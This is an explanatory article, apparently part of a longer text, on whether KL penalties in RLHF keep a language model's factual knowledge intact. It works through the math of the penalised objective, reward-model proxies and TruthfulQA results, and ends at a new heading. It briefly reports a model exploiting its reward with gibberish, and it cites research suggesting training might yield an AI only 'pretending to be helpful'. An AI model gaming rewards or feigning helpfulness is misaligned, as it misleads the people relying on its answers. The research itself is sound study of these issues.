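# Does KL regularization toward the reference model preserve factual knowledge?

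## What is the KL penalty, and what counts as preserving factual knowledge?

KL regularization limits how far a language model moves from an earlier version of itself while it is trained toward a goal. The trainer subtracts a penalty from the model's reward, and the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The technique entered language modelling in the late 2010s and became a standard part of training on human preferences. Researchers often credit it with protecting what a model learned earlier. Whether it protects facts (names, dates, capitals, who wrote what) depends on what the penalty measures and on what "protecting" means, since a model can keep a fact in one sense and lose it in another.

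### From predicting text to maximising reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. The model learns facts as a by-product, because assigning "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is" helps it predict encyclopedia text.

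Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model made by Meta. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was built by training Llama 3.1 further, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. Both models had the fact, and the later training changed how it was delivered.

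That later training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that became the template, the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote example responses, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts.
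2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that outputs a single score, to score the preferred responses higher.
3. The SFT model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted the weights toward responses with higher scores.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop as step 3 but replaces the reward model with a rule or checker, such as a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

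In either case the model in training is the policy, written π. For a prompt x it defines a probability π(y | x) for every possible response y. The penalised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where r is the reward, D is the set of training prompts and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from which the trainer measures divergence. The KL coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. In the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it "prices movement away from the reference distribution". A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it go further in search of reward. (The best possible policy under this objective is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied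 by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.)

### What the divergence measures

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model can give only two responses to a question about Australia's capital, Canberra or Sydney. The reference model says Canberra with probability 0.9 and Sydney with probability 0.1. After some training the policy says each with probability 0.5. Then

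$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.294+0.805=0.511\text{ nats}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats}$$

The order of the two models in the KL matters. Putting the policy first gives reverse KL, the usual penalty, which averages over the policy's own responses. Putting the reference model first gives forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses. If the reference model says Sydney one time in ten and the policy never does, reverse KL is ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, while forward KL is infinite. Neither value depends on which answer is true. If the reference model had said Canberra only one time in ten, the policy could have dropped that correct answer with the same reverse KL of 0.105 nats. Reverse KL is large in the opposite case, when the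 policy puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*.

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and nobody can list them all, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. The policy writes a response and both models score it. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm turns the comparison into a sum:

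$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\Big[\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

For example, suppose the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 under the policy and 0.25, 0.9 and 0.4 under the reference. The log ratios are 0.693, 0 and 0.693, which add up to 1.386 nats. With β = 0.1, the trainer subtracts 0.139 from the reward. A single log ratio is negative when the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, but the average over many responses cannot be negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trainers usually add the reward model's score at the last token but apply the penalty at every token.

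The KL estimate covers only the training prompts and the responses the policy samples for them. A fact that no prompt involves adds nothing to this estimate, and one that rarely comes up adds little.

β and the divergence itself are also easy to confuse. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let a controller adjust β, raising it when the policy had strayed too far and lowering it when the policy had room to spare. Their targets were 6 nats for one task and 10 for another, on responses of 24 tokens. Ten nats means that a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, or roughly 1.5 times as likely at each token. People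 now speak of a KL budget for the total divergence that a run may use or ends up using. A paper that reports β alone has not said how much of a budget its model spent.

### Which model serves as the reference

The reference model is a frozen model chosen by the trainer, usually the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used their SFT model, and *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes the common arrangement in which the reference model, the SFT model and the policy's starting point are the same. Ziegler and colleagues used references closer to pretraining, with GPT-2 without fine-tuning for summarisation and GPT-2 further trained on a corpus of books for story continuation. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports an experiment that used a frozen copy of the base model. Some methods update the reference between rounds of training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025)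 uses the SFT model for the first round and the previous round's checkpoint for each later one.

The choice of reference model limits what the KL penalty can preserve, even if the penalty works perfectly. A policy with zero divergence from an SFT model behaves exactly like it, so it has the same difficulty recalling any facts that SFT made harder to access and the same habit of guessing, if SFT taught one. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT model for 16 passes over the data because longer training improved reward-model scores and human ratings, even though loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, without directly considering factual recall.

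Resetting the reference model to the current model each round weakens the constraint further. The penalty starts again from zero each time, so several modest changes can move the model further from the base model than any single round would have allowed.

### Why researchers introduced the penalty

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained one network on melodies and another on molecules written as strings of text, froze a copy of each, and then used reinforcement learning to impose rules of music theory or rewards for drug-like properties. Earlier work had let reinforcement learning overwrite the original network, which is risky when the reward captures only part of what one wants,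 so they used the frozen copy to supply the rest. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the same penalty to chatbots and split it into two parts. One part rewards the policy for words to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, which keeps the dialogue realistic. The other rewards variety, which counters the tendency of dialogue systems to collapse into a few dull replies.

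Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to large pretrained language models trained on human preferences. They said it was meant to encourage variety, to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and, for story continuation, to keep the text coherent and on topic while people judged only its style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeats the first two purposes for summaries, and neither paper lists preserving facts as a purpose.

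Without the penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment gave the same continuation twice to the same story opening, a string of "These These These" and "easily easily easily". This gibberish earned a high reward. Later in the same project, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was trained toward the lowest human ratings while still penalized for drifting from natural language. It wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the opening. The penalty had kept the language natural, as intended, but placed very little restriction on content.

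Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even when the reward model has no flaws to exploit. With the penalty, the goal is to match a spread-out distribution. One benefit they mentioned bears on facts. A model that keeps a full distribution also keeps usable estimates of its own uncertainty. In large models, these estimates tend to be well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence agrees with how often the model is right.

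### How "preserves knowledge" became attached

Work on KL control described it as preserving learned information from the start. In 2016, Jaques and colleagues said that *Sequence Tutor* maintained "information originally learned from data", meaning what typical melodies and molecules look like. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) presented KL control as a response to "catastrophic forgetting". That phrase normally describes a network that loses an old skill while learning a new one, but the paper used it to mean forgetting the original distribution. Its example was a model that ends up repeating one nonsensical but inoffensive sentence.

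By 2025, papers often dropped the qualifier. *Direct Advantage Regression* states that the penalty's purpose is "to preserve previously acquired knowledge", with preventing the exploitation of reward errors as a second aim. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, describe staying close to the pretrained model as a way to avoid degrading basic capabilities. But a training run only keeps the average divergence modest over a particular set of prompts. This is much weaker than keeping the trained and reference models' probabilities nearly the same on everything, which would ensure nearly the same answers to factual questions.

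*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base model predicts how much the fine-tuned model has forgotten. However, this divergence can be small even without a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) tested the penalty itself and found that removing it did not reduce accuracy on a sequence of earlier tasks, though training became unstable in the later stages.

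InstructGPT's design is also hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. Ouyang and colleagues' only stated purpose for the KL penalty was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. When RLHF made the model worse at several public benchmarks, a loss they called an alignment tax, they used a different method and mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* likewise uses a KL term to control deviation and a separate loss on other text to guard against forgetting.

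### Three meanings of "preserved"

Preserving a model's knowledge of a fact during training could mean that the network still stores the fact, that the model gives it when forced to answer, or that the model has not become more likely to state falsehoods.

Storage is the hardest to observe. Researchers usually probe for it by leaving a blank where the fact belongs and looking at the probabilities the model gives to candidate words, including words it would never output. *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a yes-or-no verdict is too crude and proposes a graded measure, which compares the model's predictions before and after someone supplies the fact. If the predictions barely change, the model presumably had the fact already. KL divergence is one of the measures used for this comparison, but this use is unrelated to the KL penalty in training.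 A failed probe does not show that a fact is gone, since a different wording might have brought it out.

Forced-answer accuracy is the share of factual questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't allowed to decline. We can measure it without a theory of how the network works internally. But it depends on the format of the question and on how the model has learned to respond, so the model can answer incorrectly even when the fact is stored in its weights.

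Hallucination rate is the share of answers, or of separate claims in longer answers, that are false. It depends on knowledge and on abstention, which is how readily the model says "I don't know". Training can change abstention a lot without changing knowledge. The invented numbers below describe one model given the same 100 questions before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
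| Correct when forced to answer | 50 | 50 |
| Correct when free to decline | 45 | 48 |
| False when free to decline | 10 | 42 |
| Declined | 45 | 10 |
| False, as a share of all questions | 10% | 42% |
| False, as a share of answers attempted | 18% | 47% |

The model scores no lower on the forced test, but a user who simply asks the questions gets four times as many false answers. The last two rows differ only in their denominator. Published hallucination rates use both denominators, so two rates can differ and both be correct. Conversely, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and might still score 50 when forced to answer.

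Such a shift can require little divergence. If every question had the odds in the table and the wording within each kind of response stayed the same, moving from the "before" column to the "after" column would produce a divergence of about 0.48 nats per response. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 and 10 nats. Real questions vary, and the true divergence could be much higher. Still, a penalty loose enough to let a model change its style may not be tight enough to stop it from guessing.

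### The tests

Three of the standard tests mostly measure whether the model can produce the right answer. TriviaQA consists of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, which researchers often have models answer without access to documents. PopQA has about 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata and records how popular each subject is on Wikipedia, so researchers can score famous and obscure subjects separately. MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, and also tests a good deal of reasoning. The model must pick one of four options for each question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

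SimpleQA and PersonQA, both from OpenAI, come closer to making the distinction in the table. SimpleQA contains short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and classifies responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. PersonQA contains questions about public figures and measures accuracy and hallucination rate separately.

TruthfulQA tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. It has 817 questions that many people get wrong. FActScore evaluates long answers, typically biographies, by splitting them into small separate claims and calculating the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

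Abstention also complicates TruthfulQA, which counts declining to answer as truthful. Ouyang and colleagues therefore reported truthful answers and answers that were both truthful and informative. When they told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended more than GPT-3 to give uninformative answers rather than false ones. Their best-known hallucination figures, 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, count responses that add information missing from a text the user supplied, as in summarisation. A model can avoid that error without remembering any facts.

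## What does the penalised objective do to the odds between true and false answers?

For a single prompt, the penalised objective has an exact solution. A perfectly trained policy would keep the reference model's odds between a true answer and a false one only if both received the same reward.

### The best possible policy

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. With the divergence written out in full, the objective is

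$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Since r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

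$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy. The other term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. (Direct preference optimization starts from the same formula.)

The last line also shows that a policy π falls short of the best achievable value by exactly β KL(π‖π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes. Unlike the penalty, this divergence measures distance from π* rather than from the reference model. Training under a KL penalty therefore pulls the policy toward π*, and the reference model matters only because π* is built from it.

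### The log-odds rule

Dividing the optimal probability of one answer, a, by that of another, b, cancels Z. In logarithms,

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds exactly, whatever the value of β. If one answer's reward is higher by Δ, its odds against the other are multiplied by exp(Δ/β). Whether an answer is true affects these odds only through the reward or the reference model.

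Suppose someone asks for the date of a treaty. The reference model gives the right date with probability 0.60, one particular wrong date with probability 0.25, and "I don't know" with probability 0.15. Let β be 0.1. The table shows the best policy under three invented sets of rewards.

| Rewards (right date, wrong date, "I don't know") | Right date | Wrong date | "I don't know" | KL from reference (nats) |
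|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

When both dates earn 1.0 and abstention earns 0.8, each date gains a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.39, relative to abstention. The three weights are 0.60 × 7.39 = 4.43, 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85, and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 6.43, gives the probabilities in the table. The right date is still 2.4 times as likely as the wrong one, so by that measure the model's knowledge is intact. But out of every 100 people who ask, 29 now get a false date where 25 did before. (Another nine get the true one, and the share of attempted answers that are false stays at 29%.)

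A reward that is 0.1 higher for the wrong date than for the right one divides the odds in favour of the right date by e, from 2.4 to 0.88. The wrong date becomes the most likely answer, so a system that always outputs the most likely answer switches from right to wrong. Trainers usually fit a reward model so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If they use those scores without rescaling, a difference of 0.1 means that raters prefer the wrong date only 52.5% of the time.

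The last set of rewards slightly favours true answers, and it cuts false answers by half. The resulting divergence is almost the same as when false answers became more common, so we cannot tell from the size of the divergence whether the model has become more or less truthful.

The rule applies to complete responses, and a model can state the same fact in many wordings. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore splits the penalty into a part for the total probability of correct responses and parts for the odds within the correct and incorrect groups. A reward for style can shift that total even if both dates get the same average reward. Suppose the reference model states the wrong date in two equally common ways, a plain one with a reward of 0.9 and a confident one with a reward of 1.1, while every wording of the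 right date gets 1.0. Both dates average 1.0, but the exponential raises the probability of the confident wording more than it lowers that of the plain one, so the odds for the right date fall from 2.4 to about 1.6.

Reversing the direction of the penalty, to forward KL, does not remove the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep the odds they had under the reference model. With the rewards that favour the wrong date, the formula gives the wrong date a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.41.

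### The optimum as Bayesian conditioning

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis accounts for new evidence (the likelihood), then rescales the results to get the posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

Their appendix makes the reading exact by defining a yes-or-no event, that a response is "optimal", with probability exp(r(y)). Rewards must be zero or negative, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Conditioning the reference model on this event gives π* with β = 1. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Nobody can compute this posterior directly, because Z is a sum over every possible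 response. Training instead adjusts the policy to raise a lower bound on ln Z, and with β = 1 that bound is the penalised objective. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference.

The same construction works for facts, provided the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is true. Suppose a fact-checker gives the right date a 0.9 chance of being correct and the wrong date a 0.3 chance. At β = 1, the odds for the right date triple from 2.4 to 7.2, the ordinary Bayesian update. Setting β = 0.1 instead multiplies them by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, as if ten independent fact-checkers had reached the same verdict. A small β therefore counts the same evidence many times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes training with no penalty as an infinite update, which treats the evidence as absolute truth.

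Hubinger and colleagues ask whether RLHF produces a model that still predicts text, but under an added condition, or an agent that pursues reward. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. They argue that if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. That would also be reassuring about factual knowledge, since conditioning a model on good evidence should make it more accurate.

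### What the reward is evidence of

A rater's approval is evidence of truth only to the extent that the rater can recognise truth. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictive model can be conditioned on what a camera shows, such as a diamond in a vault, but not on whether the diamond is really there. Similarly, a reward model trained on ratings conditions the policy on approval rather than on truth. If raters slightly prefer the wrong date, the correct Bayesian update on their approval makes the wrong date more likely, even with perfect training.

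More than one condition can also fit the same rewards. Hubinger and colleagues note that training for helpfulness could yield the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". For questions about dates, raters might give high scores to answers that are right, that look right to someone in a hurry, or that sound sure. These conditions lead to different answers on obscure questions, which raters are least able to check.

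Korbak and colleagues accept that reward models are imperfect proxies. They point out that the annotators who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed only 72% of the time, which makes the "true" preference hard to identify. Disagreement unrelated to accuracy may average out over many comparisons, but a shared preference for confident answers would not.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Failing that, they suggest bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update. This bound is loose for factual odds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the odds between two answers can still change by a factor of up to exp(10), about 22,000.

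With a reliable checker, the same factor favours the true answer. If the right date earns 1 and the wrong date earns 0, the optimal policy gives the wrong date about once in 50,000 attempts. But most RLVR training scores only the final answer to a maths or coding problem. A false date mentioned along the way doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is correct, so the odds between true and false asides stay the same as in the reference model.

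### Whether training reaches the optimum

In small problems, training can follow the formula closely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible answers and two high-reward regions. One region earned a reward of 0.75 and was likely under the reference model, while the other earned 1.0 and was much less likely. They predicted from the rewards and reference probabilities alone that the policy would switch to the higher-reward region once β fell below about 0.132. The trained policy made that switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

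Their experiment with a language model fits the formula less well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their reference odds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the trained model gave the same number almost every time. In most runs that number was 1, which the base model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 cannot have been at the optimum, because the formula never reverses the order of two equally rewarded answers.

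Gradient training is one reason for this. In the simplest case, where the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, a step of reward maximisation changes each score in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. If both dates had the same above-average reward, the right date's score would at first rise 2.4 times as fast as the wrong date's, widening the gap between them. This helps accuracy when the reference model favours the right answer but hurts it when the model favours a wrong one. The KL term pulls the odds back toward their reference value, but only weakly if β is small. At β = 0.1, a KL divergence of one nat from π* lowers the penalised reward by only 0.1.

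Training can also miss a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives, even when the objective favours it. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a perfect checker scores that answer 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give that answer 96% of the time. But the policy learns only from responses it samples, and a batch of eight would contain this answer less than 1% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) describes this limit in RLVR more generally, noting that the penalty stabilises training but restricts exploration to what the reference model already makes likely.

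Some training algorithms also change the reward before updating the policy. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) describes how group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for RLVR, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. If four of eight responses to the treaty question give the right date and earn 1.0, while the other four give the wrong date and earn 1.1, standardisation widens the gap from 0.1 to about 1.9. If that gap stayed fixed, the odds at β = 0.1 would move by a factor of more than 100 million, compared with 2.7 for the raw rewards. In practice the standard deviation changes as the policy does, so GRPO has no fixed π* of the kind derived above. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO's estimate of the penalty may have followed forward KL by accident.

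The derivation also treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any distribution. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a real model may be unable to represent the posterior. A real policy also uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that earns reward on coding questions can change the odds between two dates on a history question that never appeared in training, where no reward or penalty applied.

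### As β goes to zero

With the rewards that favour the wrong date by 0.1, lowering β changes the optimum as follows.

| β | Right date | Wrong date | "I don't know" | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | about 0 | 1.39 |

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. The total divergence is still only 1.39 nats, far below Ziegler and colleagues' targets, because making an answer certain produces a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the answer's probability under the reference model.

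*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalised objective causes collapse. They use the same mathematics but disagree about what counts as collapse. For someone asking about the treaty, a correct date that appears once in 10,000 answers is effectively lost, even if the network still stores it.

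If both dates earn the same reward, shrinking β does much less harm. Abstention disappears, and the probabilities of the right and wrong dates approach 0.71 and 0.29, but the odds between them stay the same for any β above zero. At β = 0, any split between the two dates earns the same expected reward, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single answer to reward maximisation itself, and says the KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning.

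GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy for collapse shows why unchanged odds are useful. They raise the rewards of responses that pass a quality threshold so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum. This suits the tasks they designed it for, which have many good answers. But if both treaty dates passed the threshold, each would have a probability of about 0.49, and the policy would lose the reference model's preference for the true date.

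In practice, trainers often limit divergence by stopping early, with or without a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which, for the same divergence, an explicit penalty produced higher scores on the reward model but didn't improve the true reward that the reward model was meant to approximate. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it may matter little which method limits divergence, though they don't think the exact Bayesian result carries over to early stopping.

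An idealised case suggests why early stopping and the KL penalty behave alike. Suppose each training step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After n steps the policy is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(nηr) and rescaled, which is the penalised optimum for β = 1/(nη). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly derives a linear drift in the log-odds between outcomes under idealised learning. So early stopping, like a larger β, limits how far a reward can shift the odds, whether the shift is toward the true answer or away from it.

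### How defenders of the Bayesian reading can reply

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. On their account, a reward that favours false dates is a wrong choice of target, while a run that collapses onto one answer is a failed approximation. Neither problem is an error in the Bayesian reading, which helps to tell them apart. That seems right, but it means the reading helps diagnose training problems without giving a reason to expect facts to survive training.

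A reward that leads to the desired distribution always exists, as long as the reference model gives every desired answer some probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives the formula: the reward for each response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its desired probability to its reference probability. To move the probabilities of the treaty answers to 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, the rewards would be about 0.03, −0.16 and 0. But whoever sets those rewards must already know which date is right. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that trainers need not rely on rewards alone, since RLHF is a special case of the broader task of matching a chosen distribution. That gives trainers more freedom in setting the target, but someone still has to supply the correct facts.

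One can also sample from the posterior without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs several attempts at a task in parallel with a frozen model, uses a small separate network to predict how much reward each attempt will earn, and repeatedly drops the weak attempts and copies the strong ones. On simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks, this beat prompting and, with enough computation, GRPO. The frozen model cannot lose any stored fact, because none of its weights change. But the log-odds rule still applies to the output, so a reward that favours the wrong date will make that date more likely in the answers.

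Korbak and colleagues value the full distribution over answers as a record of the model's uncertainty, though they grant that there is a case for converging on the best response when only the single best output matters. Critics of the reading see no reason to preserve a spread of answers to a question that has only one right answer. They would put accuracy into the reward and let the policy converge. But nobody has a reliable reward for most facts, and if the reward is poor, giving weight to the reference model is a sensible hedge. How well the hedge works depends on the reference model. If the probabilities of the two dates were swapped, the same penalty would favour the wrong date.

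## Does staying close to the reference model also keep its errors?

Suppose that, when asked about a common misconception, the reference model states the myth 70% of the time, the truth 10% and something else 20%. If the myth and the truth earn the same reward, the best policy under the KL penalty still states the myth seven times as often as the truth. By the log-odds rule, the truth becomes more likely than the myth only if its reward exceeds the myth's by more than β ln 7, which is about 0.19 at β = 0.1.

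We can also get this figure by comparing the KL penalty for correcting the error with the reward gained. Swapping the two probabilities, so that the policy gives the true answer 70% of the time, produces a divergence of 0.6 × ln 7, or 1.17 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.117. The swap moves 60% of responses from the myth to the truth, so it raises the expected reward by 0.6 times the difference between their rewards. This gain equals the penalty when the difference is 0.19.

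If reward-model scores are the log-odds of raters' preferences, a difference of 0.19 means raters choose the truth over the myth about 55% of the time. At β = 1 the required difference is 1.95, and raters would have to choose the truth about 88% of the time. Raters who believe the myth won't meet either threshold.

A reference model can get a fact wrong because a myth is common in its training text, because the fact appears there too rarely to learn, or because SFT taught the model to guess.

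### Myths learned from text

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished imitative falsehoods, which a model picks up from its training text, from errors it makes because it learned that text badly. An example of the second kind is GPT-3 giving 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123. A model that learned the same text better should multiply more accurately, but it should also repeat the superstitions in that text more reliably.

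To build the benchmark, they wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and discarded those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-3's share of truthful answers fell from 37.0% at 350 million parameters to 20.4% at 175 billion, while a human participant with internet access scored 94%. The largest model answered, for example, that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

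Much of this drop came from small models saying little that was relevant. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14.2% to 18.2%. But larger models did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question, so evasive answers don't explain the whole trend. Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd phrasing caused it. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

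The trend did not last. In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues report that the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI improved with size again, though slowly. InstructGPT's gains were small, and Anthropic's model still got worse with size unless its developers trained it to behave as if it had a prompt asking for honesty. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 58.2% on the multiple-choice version for Alibaba's Qwen 3 Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. The team's own fine-tuned versions of its base model scored between 52.2% and 55.5%. These are small models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

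The benchmark has several weaknesses:

- Filtering the questions against one model made that model look worse. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 had a slightly higher average truth score than the 6.7-billion-parameter version (0.284 against 0.258), though both did worse than the smallest (0.378).
- An outside checker disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of a sample of questions.
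- The automated judge that Lin and colleagues offered as a cheap substitute for human ratings tends to mark long, qualified answers as false, and chatbots often answer that way.
- The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Becker and colleagues mention possible contamination as one reason not to compare Qwen 3 Instruct directly with their own models.

The scoring rule that matters most for the KL penalty is that abstaining counts as truthful. A prompt that encouraged honesty raised the largest GPT-3's share of truthful answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but its share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. A policy trained on human preferences could improve its score in the same way, by answering "I have no comment" instead of repeating the myth, without becoming any more likely to give the true answer.

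### Facts too rare to learn

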